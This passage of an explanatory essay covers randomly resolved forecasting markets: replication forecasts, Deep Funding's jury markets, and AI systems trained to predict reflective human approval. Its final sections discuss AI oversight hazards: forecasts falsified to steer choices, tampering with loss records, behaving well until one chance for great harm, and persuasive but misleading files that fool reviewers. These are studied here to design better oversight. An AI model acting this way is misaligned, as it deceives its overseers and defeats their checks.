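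The teams designed all three programs to predict what human experts would say about a claim, so this part of SCORE did involve forecasts of judgement. The programs matched the overall spread of the experts' answers modestly well, but they couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't, which the human forecasters could do to some extent. A program that closely predicted the forecasters' opinion of each claim should have picked up some of that ability, so these programs had probably learned the general pattern of expert opinions but not the reasons behind particular ones.

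People from the Synthetic Markets team then tried mixing agents with human traders. In April 2023, they ran markets on 30 SCORE claims with 97 researchers, as reported in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026). Each agent, which wasn't a language model, bought shares when a paper resembled one from an earlier replication project, judging by 41 features such as its statistics, authors and journal. An evolutionary algorithm had tuned the agents on 402 past replications, keeping and varying those that made money.

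The human traders worked under a form of random resolution. They traded in five markets at a time, with $25 to invest in each, and kept their winnings from only one, which the organisers chose by lottery after trading closed.

The prices published by Chakravorti and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that mixed markets generally matched or beat markets of agents alone. The agents' final price was between 61% and 76% on every claim, so they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate and were right about the 17 that did. The mixed markets were right about 16.

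Their Brier scores were equally close. The Brier score is the quadratic score written as a penalty, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Calculated from the published prices, the scores were 0.249 for the agents alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets. On the 15 claims that also had a human-only market, the humans scored 0.244 and the mixed markets 0.258. With so few claims, all of these results are consistent with the forecasters having no knowledge of the outcomes.

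### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

More recent programs have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science, the non-profit organisation that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public contest for automated forecasts. Its first report, *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), says that teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and some key statistics, plus hundreds of past replication results for training. They could use language models, AI agents or any other automated method. The Center's reports don't identify the models the teams chose.

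| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Teams that beat a constant 50% | Replication rate, top-rated fifth of claims | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

In the first round, teams would have done better to answer 50% every time. The organisers then released that round's results as extra training data, and every team beat the 50% baseline in the second round. According to a preprint on the first two rounds, the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, and the median share of correct answers rose from 51% to 63%. The best programs, according to the preprint, did as well as or better than earlier attempts to predict these claims, depending on which attempts are compared.

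The third round was a harder test because the claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. The programs still ranked claims fairly well, but their probabilities were less accurate. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that teams may have expected too many successes. Replications had succeeded 52% and 55% of the time in the first two rounds, but 46% of the time in the third. Forecasting software trained on one batch of verdicts could have the same problem when the next batch covers a different subject.

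These figures somewhat overstate the programs' accuracy because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which the organisers could identify only after seeing the results. An organiser who needs provisional answers has to choose a program beforehand. Even judged by the teams' best sets, the second-round forecasts weren't good enough for the Center to rely on. In its report on that round, the Center set a target of consistent Brier scores below 0.20, a fifth better than the score for always saying 50%.

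## What happened when Deep Funding used such a market to share out money?

Deep Funding divides money among the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on. Traders and AI models forecast how much credit a jury would give each project, and the forecasts determine the payments. Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the 2018 market on a moderator's decisions, had the original idea of letting AI do most of the evaluating, with a few human judgments to guide it. The organisers ran a trial in late 2025, then a round with $350,000 to give away.

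Yeung and colleagues, who designed the market, wanted to avoid results like those of an earlier grant round, in which a website that charts Ethereum data received as much money as the guild behind Ethereum's core software.

### Three linked markets

The organisers' progress report, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, describes three markets:

- The first sets each project's weight, meaning its share of the money. Each project has a token that pays whatever share of the credit the jury gives it, so a 3% share pays 3 cents. The shares add up to 100%.
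- The second sets each project's originality, which is the share of its money that it keeps instead of passing on to the software it builds on (its dependencies). An UP token pays the jury's originality score, and a DOWN token pays the remainder of the dollar.
- The third divides the money that a project passes on among its dependencies.

Suppose the first market gives go-ethereum, one of the programs that run the network, a weight of 10%. That entitles it to $35,000. If the second market puts its originality at 80%, it keeps $28,000 and its dependencies share the other $7,000. A dependency with a 20% weight in the third market gets $1,400. The actual price of go-ethereum was 3.1%, or about $10,850. Only Foundry, a toolkit for developers, had a higher price, at 3.3%.

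In the first market, jurors compare pairs of projects, and a formula turns their answers into a weight for every project, so every token pays out. In the other two markets, jurors evaluate only some of the projects, but traders can still bet on all of them cheaply by using the conditional tokens described earlier.

### The trial of late 2025

In the trial, jurors made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. The organisers used these to score 30 computer models in a contest and to settle a market on project weights, where traders had staked over $10,000. According to Drips' *Ethereum Deep Funding*, the page that lists the payments, the money was divided according to the winning contest model, so the market prices didn't decide who got paid.

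About $44,000 went into the market to make trading possible, and about $38,000 came back. The organisers regard the other $6,000 as the cost of the information, assuming that trading moved prices closer to the jury's weights. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* doesn't report whether it did.

The organisers also subsidised ten model builders to trade. Five made a profit and three made a small loss, which the organisers took as good news. But five profits out of ten are weak evidence of skill, because the $6,000 went to traders, apart from any fees, so traders as a group were bound to make a profit.

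Contest entrants and market traders were forecasting slightly different verdicts. Yeung and colleagues chose a formula for the market that limits the influence of extreme answers but kept a formula without that limit for the contest, so the same comparisons could produce different weights.

### A $350,000 round with $1,500 of early trading

The larger round was part of GG24, a programme run by Gitcoin, which funds open-source software. The model that won the trial picked 80 of 201 new candidates. The organisers then removed apps and inactive projects, leaving 53, and added 44 projects from the trial, plus Deep Funding's own software, for a total of 98. The same model set the starting prices.

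By the time of the progress report, trades totaled only $1,500, or about $15 per project, so prices must still have been largely the model's own estimates. Each percentage point of weight was worth $3,500, more than twice the value of all the trading so far.

Like Buterin, the organisers expect anyone who inflates a price to lose money to other traders. Whether that happens depends on how much the others sell. Suppose go-ethereum has its $35,000 and buys UP tokens until its originality price rises from 80% to 100%. If the jury then says 80%, go-ethereum loses an average of 10 cents per token. But the higher price lets it keep an extra $7,000, so it comes out ahead unless it has to buy more than 70,000 tokens. That would require far more selling than had taken place in this market.

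To attract traders, the market's operator, Seer, offered trading credits to people who had done well. They could keep any profit, and if they lost money they had to return only what was left. The credits help skilled people who have no money to stake, but they also reward gambling. Someone who knows nothing can stake a $100 credit on a fair coin toss and gain $50 on average.

The organisers said the round would end when Gitcoin's next programme, GG25, closed. They would then publish the evaluations, settle the bets and fix the payments. Gitcoin's summary of GG24 reports money distributed in several other parts of the programme, but for Deep Funding it gives only the size of the fund and the numbers of projects and evaluations. In a July 2026 budget report in *Gitcoin DAO*, MathildaDV (2026) announced that Gitcoin's funding would move from Ethereum and open-source software to local projects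 such as mutual aid. That affects what later rounds will fund, but it doesn't show what happened to the $350,000.

### Verdicts that took minutes

Deep Funding's jurors spent a few minutes on a comparison, far less than the 40 hours Samantha spends on a paper. kronosapiens, a volunteer who helped design the jury process, analysed 611 early votes by 51 jurors and found that the median time per vote was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. The later process allowed for 2 to 20 minutes per question. The market therefore forecast quick expert opinions more than careful deliberation.

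Those opinions often conflicted. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury's new voting app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. The analysis by kronosapiens found a similar rate of disagreement over core projects, with two jurors agreeing on 63% of 60 pairs. They agreed on 89% of 28 pairs of dependencies, where the differences were more obvious. If every juror had the same chance of picking the project that most jurors favour, a 40% disagreement rate would put that chance at about 72%.

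Jurors who thought for longer didn't seem to judge better, and kronosapiens suggests asking for more votes, made faster. But the data can't show whether careful study would help, since half the votes on core projects took less than three minutes.

Jurors also stated how many times more valuable the better project was. Their median answer was 5. Niemerg calculated the weights that best fitted all the answers together, and the median ratio between projects was only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold. But disagreement among jurors could explain much of the gap. If 72% of jurors say A is worth five times B, and 28% say the reverse, averaging the logarithms of their answers gives a ratio of about 2.

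Extreme answers can move a lot of money. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. Niemerg found that this answer, combined with the other data, gave Solidity about 25% of all the funding, a consequence the juror had no way of seeing.

The new round had even less data per project. By the time of the progress report, jurors had made about 200 comparisons among the 98 projects, so each project had appeared in about four. If those jurors were as inconsistent as the ones in the trial, chance alone could easily double or halve a project's weight, so a project that deserved $3,500 might get $1,750 or $7,000.

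More jurors would help, but few took part. After about three months, some 50 people had logged in to the new app and roughly 20 had finished. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally. Niemerg thinks the main obstacle was motivation, and suggests a project should receive money only if somebody connected with it completes the evaluation. These people know their software well but have a stake in the answer. In the go-ethereum example, a juror from the project could help it keep another $7,000 by overstating its originality.

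### Can a price be better than the verdict behind it?

Yeung and colleagues argue that market prices can remove the noise from the jury's verdicts. Write w for a project's true share of the credit, which nobody can measure, b for the jury's bias, and e for random error that averages zero. Then

verdict = w + b + e

expected verdict = w + b

Someone who buys the project's token at price c expects to make w + b − c, so a perfectly informed trader will push the price to w + b. The random error doesn't affect this price because nobody can predict it.

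Suppose a project deserves 2%, but jurors overrate famous projects like this one by an average of one percentage point. One jury might give it 1.5% and another 4.5%. If the organisers paid according to the jury's verdict, the project would get $5,250 or $15,750, depending on which jury judged it. Well-informed traders would price it at 3%, so paying by the market price would give it $10,500 whichever jury judged it, which is still $3,500 more than it deserves.

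The designers propose hiding the bias from traders, for example by keeping the jurors' names secret until trading ends. They argue that traders who know nothing about b will push the price to w. This works for the quirks of individual jurors, because traders who don't know whether an admirer or a critic of the project will be on the jury can't price in either view. But secrecy can't hide a bias that most potential jurors share, and traders can study past verdicts. The organisers published 628 comparisons from the trial, and model builders trained on data of this kind.

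One of them, Anas, describes such a lesson in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a thread where contestants explained their methods. He first tried to predict the jury's weights from how much other software depends on each project, but dropped the measure because the correlation was −0.13, too weak to be useful. Jurors gave the highest weights to specifications and to programs that run the network, which little other software builds on. The jurors may have been right, but if they were wrong, a trader would still have made money by copying their mistake.

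### What forecasters did once they could see the verdicts

The organisers ran another modelling contest alongside the round. Before they released any of the jury's weights, a contestant called Ash submitted a copy of the market prices. Its error, the sum of the absolute differences between the market's weights and the jury's, was 0.3879. Following the market instead of the jury would have sent about 19% of the money (half the error) to different projects. Ash's best model at that stage had an error of 0.2504, but he had tuned it over many scored attempts, so comparing the two isn't a fair test of the market.

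On June 3, 2026, the organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. A contestant called Achankun copied those 50 weights, gave the other 48 projects almost no weight, and reported reaching first place on the public scoreboard with almost no error. The final ranking was to use further jury data, so this entry could still do badly. Contestants were still waiting for that ranking when the contest closed on June 19. His entry was useless for the other 48 projects. Samantha's organiser prevents this kind of neglect by taking forecasts before the draw.

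Publishing verdicts while trading is open also stops the market from filtering out noise in the jury's decisions. If traders learn that the jury has given 4.5% to a project that deserves 2%, the token is worth 4.5 cents, and they will push the price there. The organisers had planned to publish the evaluations only after trading ended. If trading was still open in June, traders had a strong incentive to price the jury's random errors into the tokens of those 50 projects.

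### Who decides which judgments count?

The designers' argument about originality prices assumes that jurors evaluate projects chosen at random. The voting app asks each juror about the originality of three random projects. In an earlier description of Deep Funding on Gitcoin's website, the jury also judged a random selection.

But under Yeung and colleagues' plan for a permanent version, the jury would judge a market when its price is volatile or when somebody pays for a check. They rely on the threat of a check to deter manipulation, but choosing markets this way can distort prices, as explained earlier. Volatility is an especially awkward trigger because traders can create it. Someone who expects to profit from a verdict could trade back and forth until the market qualifies for one.

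Gitcoin's rules for the $350,000 round go further by letting the organisers replace the price with their own judgment if they suspect manipulation. The example in the rules is a model that gives everything to one project. A project's payment may therefore depend on what the organisers consider suspicious.

For the main market, the app lets jurors choose some of the projects they compare. Each juror picks the three she thinks most valuable and then gets seven random ones, any of which she can swap for another random one. Niemerg wanted more data on the top projects because they receive the most money. But this gives a project's admirers extra influence. Suppose 4 of 20 jurors love a project and always pick it. The app will show it at random to only about one of the other 16. The project then has about five judges, four of them admirers, although admirers make up only a fifth of the jury.

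After the jurors vote, a committee of three decides which comparisons to use, based on how well the jurors explained them. Some filter is necessary because anyone with an Ethereum Name Service name, a kind of public username, can submit judgments. But traders then have to forecast the judgments the committee will accept. If the committee finds arguments for famous projects more convincing, the prices of those projects will rise, even if the jurors as a whole don't favour them.

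The committee's members also have ties to the projects. Two belong to a guild of tool developers whose software is in the round, and the third helps run Deep Funding, which is itself on the list. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, acknowledge its power and have asked for suggestions. They also plan to track the share of judgments it accepts. Publishing the rejected judgments too would let anyone recalculate the weights with them included.

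### AI advice for the jury

Few jurors know all 98 projects, so the app shows them an AI-written summary of each one. Jurors praised this feature more than any other, and Niemerg reports that it gave some of them the confidence to make comparisons they might have skipped. The app also recommends an answer, with a ratio and a short explanation. Niemerg intended the recommendation as a reference point that jurors could accept or reject.

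David Gasquez's work influenced both the starting prices and the advice to the jurors who would settle the bets. He was a contestant whose model appears to have won the trial, since Drips links to his code, and Niemerg based the advice on weights Gasquez produced. The AI had each project's rank under those weights when it wrote its summaries, and it was instructed to depart from the weights in fewer than 10% of its recommendations. If jurors follow the advice, prices will look accurate for the same reason they do when a judge defers to the market.

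The problem could be worse for dependencies. Project maintainers see a table already filled in with the AI's suggested weights, and correct the ones they disagree with. This saves them a lot of work, because a project may have 70 dependencies and a maintainer typically changes only four to seven entries. Anas expected most jurors to change few of the AI's weights, so he treated them as his best guide to the verdict. In another contestant's model, the AI's ranking of the dependencies accounted for 60% of the predictive power.

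There are signs that maintainers thought for themselves. In the published verdict for Prysm, one of the programs that run the network, three dependencies have exactly 20% each and a fourth has 10%, which look like numbers a person typed in. Several maintainers told Niemerg that the AI had correctly identified the most important dependencies, so some agreement would be likely even if they judged independently. The organisers could measure how much the AI's suggestions influence jurors by hiding them from a random half.

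### Why not pay according to the jury directly?

Gasquez has become one of the scheme's main critics. In his notes on Deep Funding, he asks why the organisers don't skip the market and divide the money directly from the jurors' comparisons. He also warns that entering the market early can matter more than having a good model, and that a project may gain by pushing up its price at the last minute. The choice of formula also has a large effect on how the money is divided. The formula used in the pilot gave 30% of the weight to a single project, a collection of proposals for changing Ethereum, and jurors didn't find that reasonable.

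His question is hardest to answer for the first market. The jury has to produce a weight for every project anyway, so the market saves no judging, and its only advantage is that it may remove noise. The case for a market is stronger for dependencies. The contest asked for 3,677 dependency weights across 83 projects, while the published verdicts covered 162 weights in three projects. Niemerg argues that the market makes it possible to collect less data, because traders will price the dependencies that no juror evaluates. But if traders ignore those dependencies, the AI's starting weights will determine how the money is shared.

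The organisers also see forecasts as a backup for when an ordinary grant round goes wrong. In early 2025 they ran a contest to predict how Gitcoin's previous programme would divide $1.5 million. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that 11 models entered within 36 hours and that the best, by Gasquez, had a typical error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing. If fake accounts distorted a vote, the organisers could pay according to the winning model instead. They admit they haven't worked out how to stop whoever runs a round from choosing the list that favours their associates. One reader replied that he had seen no demand for simulated rounds and doubted anyone would pay for them.

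Gasquez also objects that nobody has defined success, so nobody can show that Deep Funding works better than the alternatives. The claim about noise, at least, can be tested. The organisers could record the final prices before any verdicts are public, then have two separate juries judge the same projects. If the prices predict the second jury's weights better than the first jury's weights do, the market has removed some noise. This test would not detect a bias that both juries share.

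## How far is such a market a model for an AI that predicts reflective approval?

One AI could replace all of Samantha's forecasters, and it could predict verdicts on its own actions as well as on research papers. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI to decide on a million possible purchases a year. The group wants to make only the purchases its staff would approve of after studying them properly, including whether the supplier is reliable and treats its workers decently. A panel of staff needs days to study one purchase, so it can study only 500 a year.

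### From trading to training

The scheme would work like this:

1. For each possible purchase, the AI predicts the probability that the panel would approve of it after studying it.
2. The AI buys if that probability is high enough.
3. A lottery picks 500 of the million decisions, including some where the AI decided not to buy, and the panel gives a verdict on each.
4. A training program compares the 500 verdicts with the AI's predictions and adjusts the AI to reduce its errors.

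The fourth step takes the place of paying forecasters. The program measures each error with a loss, which is a score written as a penalty, such as (r − J)². Here r is the AI's prediction and J is 1 if the panel approves and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the panel approves of purchases like this one with probability q. If we treat r as a number that training can adjust directly, the average adjustment is proportional to

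−p × 2(r − q)

where p is the resolution rate. The adjustment is zero only when r equals q, whatever p is, for the same reason that honest forecasting remains a trader's best strategy. A low p slows the learning down but doesn't change where it ends up.

| In Samantha's market | In the AI's training |
|---|---|
| Many forecasters | One model |
| The price | The predicted probability of approval |
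| Payment under a proper scoring rule | An adjustment that reduces a proper loss |
| Refunds on papers not drawn | No training on decisions not drawn |

### Who has proposed it

Christiano also had very intelligent machines in mind when he devised the betting scheme for Alice and Bob. In *human in the counterfactual loop*, he describes a machine that flips a biased coin before each decision. With a probability of perhaps 0.001%, it consults a person, who can take a long time to answer. In every case it predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on that prediction. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* contrasts this with a machine that works alone, one that follows orders, and one that a person watches and can overrule.

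Christiano argues against reducing the probability of human review to zero, because people who never review anything forget how to do it and the machine needs some examples to learn from. He also suggests testing the AI on decisions that people now make quickly or under pressure, by recording the circumstances of each decision, holding a long deliberation about it afterwards, and checking whether the AI or the person who made the decision came closer to the result. If the AI did, the objection to letting it decide becomes much weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records a recommended grant of $50,000 for him to study the idea.

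*Predicting Slow Judgments*, by the research organisation Ought, describes an attempt to collect the necessary data. Ought estimated that one careful judgment could take five hours, so it gathered many quick judgments and fewer slow ones. A program could then learn to predict the slow judgments, using the quick ones as rough guides. Evans's slides on the project, also titled *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describe an AI that takes whichever action would win the most approval after, say, five days of thought.

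Others have proposed variants. Gooen listed "AI decision validation" among the uses of his scheme, in which an AI recommends actions and a person challenges some of them, by choice or at random. Buterin's idea for Deep Funding was an open contest between models, with human juries checking a few of their answers. In 2023 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed recording small groups as they deliberated about questions of value and training a language model to simulate such deliberations on new questions.

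None of this is known to be in regular use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

### Why the AI mustn't know what the panel will check

As in a market, the lottery has to come after the prediction, and the AI must be unable to foresee the result. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) quotes Christiano's explanation that if any decision might become a training example, and the AI can't tell which, there can't be a noticeable difference between the decisions it trains on and the rest. An AI that behaves well on the training decisions must therefore behave well on the others.

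If the panel quietly skipped purchases with incomplete paperwork, human forecasters would neglect those purchases because they'd never be paid for forecasting them. Even without that motive, an AI's predictions about those purchases could be badly wrong, because nothing in its training would correct them.

In an extreme example from *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines a machine that asks for his help with 1% of questions and predicts his answer to the others. If the practice questions were random strings of characters, nearly all would be meaningless, so the machine could answer 99.999% of them correctly and still be wrong about every question anyone wanted to ask. He proposes having the machine predict which questions it will face and practise on those. The hospital group can simply hold its lottery among the purchases the AI actually considers.

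Targeted checks can also work alongside random ones. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a cheap auditing model flags suspicious answers for an expensive judge, and each unflagged answer still has a small chance of going to the judge. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the training penalises both the auditor and the model that gave the answer, so the auditor can't score well by flagging nothing. As in a market, each review has to count for more when reviews are rarer. If the chance of review is 0.1%, a missed error that the judge finds has a weight of 1,000, so a single one can greatly change the results.

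### No money at stake, and no rivals

The AI avoids some of the market's problems. It doesn't need a deposit or lose interest on one while waiting for a verdict, and it doesn't refuse to take part when a 1% chance of payment isn't worth an hour's reading. Its owner decides how much computing time to spend on each purchase and pays for it whether or not the panel checks the result.

Rare verdicts limit how much the AI can learn. Five hundred examples would be far too few to teach a program about purchasing from scratch. But Christiano points out that an advanced AI can use other evidence about what people want. If someone asks for care with some boxes, the AI can predict that she would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even if it has never seen anyone drop a box.

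The loss of competing traders is more serious. If one model makes every prediction, no better-informed trader can correct it. Running a hundred copies of the model would help little, because they would mostly share its mistakes.

A lone predictor may also gain by steering the decision, as the trader did with the solar and wind forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example from earlier work, adapted here to the hospitals. Suppose one supplier has a 50% chance of delivering on time and another has a 25% chance. The hospitals will choose whichever looks better, and the AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happens.

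| What the AI predicts | Supplier chosen | AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | The first | −0.69 |
| 20% and 25% | The second | −0.56 |

The lie earns more because the second supplier's failures are easier to predict, and nobody ever tests the false forecast about the first.

Hudson proposes using two models and scoring each on how far it beats the other. The hospitals then choose the supplier with the best forecast from either model. If one model lies as above and the other is honest, the hospitals still choose the first supplier, and the lying model is expected to finish 0.22 behind. Neither model can gain by steering the hospitals towards a predictable supplier, because that would raise the other model's score just as much. In a simple simulated environment, training on this score removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and did so faster than taking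 away the original incentive did.

The proof assumes that both models have access to the true probabilities. Two models with the same training might instead get the same probability wrong, and then neither would reveal the other's error. The hospitals need this remedy only if the panel's verdict depends on how a purchase turned out. Otherwise the panel can also judge the purchases that the AI rejected, just as Samantha can review a paper that a foundation has turned down.

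### Does the model want a good score?

Economists can assume that a trader wants money, but training only adjusts a model until its answers have a low loss. What the model ends up pursuing, if anything, is a separate question, which researchers call the problem of inner alignment.

Dai and several other researchers discussed two models, one that tries to match the panel's verdicts and another that tries to make the computer record a low loss and would tamper with the records if it could. The two behave identically on every check unless an opportunity to tamper comes up, so researchers can't distinguish them with any number of ordinary checks. They might have to examine how the models work inside.

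Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, doesn't push a model towards tampering, because it adjusts the answer to the current question and doesn't reward effects on later ones. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, answered that training might still produce a model that optimizes for later questions, if such models are simpler or easier for training to find. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

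Hudson lists ways a model could learn to influence outcomes even though nobody trained it to. It might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Its developers might keep whichever of many models scores best, which favours any model that has found a way to influence its own results. So the theorem about honest forecasting describes which answers the training rewards. It's weaker evidence of how a model will behave than of how a trader will, because we have good independent reasons to think traders want to be paid.

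### Predictions that nobody reads

A prediction can also come true because people read it. Suppose the panel's own study of a purchase would lead to a 40% chance of approval, but the panel also sees the AI's prediction and weighs the two equally. If the AI predicts 40%, the chance stays at 40%, and the AI's expected quadratic score is 0.76. If it predicts 0%, the chance falls to 20%, and the expected score rises to 0.80. An AI that chose its answers to maximise its score would therefore predict 0%.

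Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design that removes this incentive. An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if it expected nobody to read what it writes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that an "erasure event" occasionally prevents the users from seeing the answer, and the oracle earns a score only when this happens. In the example above, the panel would reach its verdict without seeing the prediction, so the chance of approval would stay at 40%. The prediction of 0% would then earn 0.60, and the honest one would earn 0.76.

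This is random resolution with the extra rule that no person sees the oracle's answer to a question picked for training. Dai points out that an erasure just means the lottery has picked that question for training. *problems with counterfactual oracles* describes the same division between training episodes, in which a secure program computes the score without anyone seeing the answer, and use episodes, in which people read the answer but the oracle learns nothing from it. Samantha follows part of this rule when she records her score before looking at the price.

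The design is particularly useful for warnings. If an ordinary oracle predicts a disaster next year and people prevent it, the oracle loses points for a false prediction. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would go wrong if nobody received the warning, so it loses no points when its readers avert the disaster.

But there may be more than one oracle. Suppose two hospital groups each run one, with separate lotteries. When the first group hides its oracle's answer, people can still read the second's. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the other has influenced, and the two could come to make predictions that confirm each other. The groups could prevent this by sharing a lottery, so that they hide both answers at the same time.

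Dai objects to calling the design safe and lists further problems, including two that hiding the answer does not solve. The oracle might predict that someone hostile will take control of the scoring, and give whatever answer that person would reward. It might also imitate a human judge imperfectly and end up predicting someone with slightly inhuman values.

### What 500 clean checks prove

Suppose the panel studies 500 of the AI's purchases, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong with any of them. If the AI makes bad purchases at a rate e, the chance of finding none in n checks is

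(1 − e)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this equal to 5% and solve for e. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is

e ≈ 3 / n

If the panel checks 500 purchases and finds no errors, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate is 0.6%, so a million purchases could include 6,000 bad ones. To bring the limit down to 100 bad purchases in a million, the panel would have to check 30,000 purchases and find no errors.

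That may be good enough if a bad purchase means overpriced bandages, but not if one mistake could kill patients. Suppose 1,000 of the million purchases are that dangerous. An ordinary lottery would pick an average of 0.5 dangerous purchases, and 61% of the time it would pick none.

The hospitals can do better by holding two lotteries, one for the dangerous purchases and one for the rest. If the panel studies 250 of the 1,000 dangerous purchases and finds no errors, it can conclude with the same confidence that no more than 10 of the 1,000 are bad. The guarantee for the other 999,000 purchases is weaker, because 250 clean checks there could miss about 12,000 bad ones. This works only if the hospitals can recognise the dangerous purchases in advance.

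A lottery of this size doesn't protect against an AI that behaves well until it has one chance to do great harm. The panel has a 0.05% chance of reviewing that decision, and its verdict may come too late. Rare checks can deter a trader because the organiser can take her deposit and raise the penalty to make up for the low chance of catching her. An AI has no deposit to lose, and retraining it afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

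### Correcting the average error

The panel can learn more from 500 verdicts by combining them with the AI's predictions, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The estimate of the overall approval rate is

average prediction on all decisions + average of (verdict − prediction) on checked decisions

Suppose the AI's predictions average 97% over a million purchases. On the 500 that the panel checks, they average 96.5%, but the panel approves of only 470, or 94%. The AI was 2.5 points too optimistic on those, so the estimate for all the purchases is 94.5%. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024) explains that the small human sample measures the bias in the machine's answers, which the formula then subtracts. The result is right on average, however bad the predictions are.

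Good predictions make the estimate more precise. With ρ for the correlation between predictions and verdicts, and with the best weight on the predictions, using them is at most as good as multiplying the number of verdicts by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

500 verdicts are worth up to 667 if ρ is 0.5, and up to about 2,600 if ρ is 0.9. In experiments with GPT-4, a language model from 2023, Boyeau and colleagues increased the effective sample size by up to 50%, which would make 500 verdicts worth 750.

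*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit that matters when an older model assesses a newer one. If the older model judges individual answers correctly no more often than the newer model gets its own task right, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the older model's predictions can at most double the value of the human verdicts. Suppose the panel would approve of 95% of a new AI's purchases, and an older model predicts the panel's verdict correctly 92% of the time. Someone who always predicted approval would be right more often than the older model, so its predictions can make 500 verdicts worth no more than 1,000.

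In the experiments, the gain was usually well below a factor of two. On a large multiple-choice exam, it exceeded two only when leading models assessed a far weaker one. The experiments also show why correction is necessary, because a model that answered 79% of the exam correctly ranked the ten best models in badly wrong order when its answers served as the answer key. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the limit is a theorem, so it applies to later models too.

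The limit rises to a factor of four if the assessor makes only half as many mistakes as the model it assesses. That can happen when an answer is much easier to judge than to produce, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised assessor. Whether it happens with reflective approval probably depends on the question. It may be easy to predict that a panel would reject a supplier that uses forced labour, but hard to predict how it would weigh a cheaper drug against slower delivery.

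*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method in simulations where several assessing models all failed on the same 8% of cases. The method's estimates remained valid because they relied on random human audits, not on the models' accuracy. With less informative models, it would only have needed more audits.

All of this concerns averages, so the hospitals would know that about 5.5% of their purchases were bad, but not which ones. Subtracting 2.5 points from every prediction wouldn't help if the AI was right about most suppliers and very wrong about a few.

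### New kinds of decision

The 500 checks cover the kinds of purchases the AI has been making. If a pandemic begins and it has to buy masks from hundreds of unfamiliar companies, last year's clean record may be a poor guide to how well it will do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists three conditions that must hold when developers train an AI on a stand-in for the real task. Success on the stand-in must reliably indicate success on the real task, this must remain true after the AI starts work, and the AI's performance must carry over to the new conditions.

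The usual reply is to keep the lottery running, so that new kinds of purchase enter the training data as soon as they appear and the AI can adjust. Dai includes this continual learning in his description of a counterfactual oracle, but warns that an AI might perform very badly while it adjusts. At the hospitals' resolution rate, the AI would buy from an average of 2,000 unfamiliar mask companies before the panel studied one of those purchases.

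The hospitals could therefore give unfamiliar purchases a much higher chance of review, and give each of those verdicts less weight so that the overall estimate stays unbiased. They could also bar the AI from making any large, irreversible purchase of a new kind until the panel has given its verdict, which would delay only those purchases. Both measures depend on a person or program noticing that a purchase is new, and a familiar product from a familiar supplier could conceal a new type of fraud.

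The panel may also be unable to judge the question well. In *implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano observes that a four-year-old's considered opinion on political economy would probably be no better than her first reaction. He hopes that adults are different, because they know how to ask what method they should use and have time to act on the answer. If he's wrong, an AI could predict our considered judgment perfectly and still give bad advice.

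### An AI that can persuade the panel

A capable AI may be able to sway a panel through writing alone, without the threats or bribes that people can use on a jury. Suppose the AI writes the file that the panel reads about each purchase. It compares 1,000 suppliers, including ten poor choices for which it could write a file that fools the panel. The panel would approve of any of those ten 99% of the time, and of the best of the other suppliers 95% of the time. If the AI picks the supplier with the highest predicted approval, it will always pick one of the ten, even though they are only 1% of the options.

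This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Christiano warns that an exhaustive search for the best answer may turn up one that is very persuasive but not accurate. The checks won't reveal the problem, because the panel approves of the purchases it studies, which makes the AI's predictions look accurate.

As a precaution, the AI can choose at random among all the suppliers above some threshold, such as 90%. If 100 honest suppliers and the ten misleading ones pass, the chance of choosing a misleading one falls to 1 in 11. The hospitals give up some quality because the AI no longer looks for the best supplier.

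Another option is to keep the AI's writing away from the panel, as in a counterfactual oracle. This works when the panel can investigate for itself, but it can't easily investigate whether a complicated piece of software is safe to install. In such cases the AI's help may be the only way to reach a sensible verdict.

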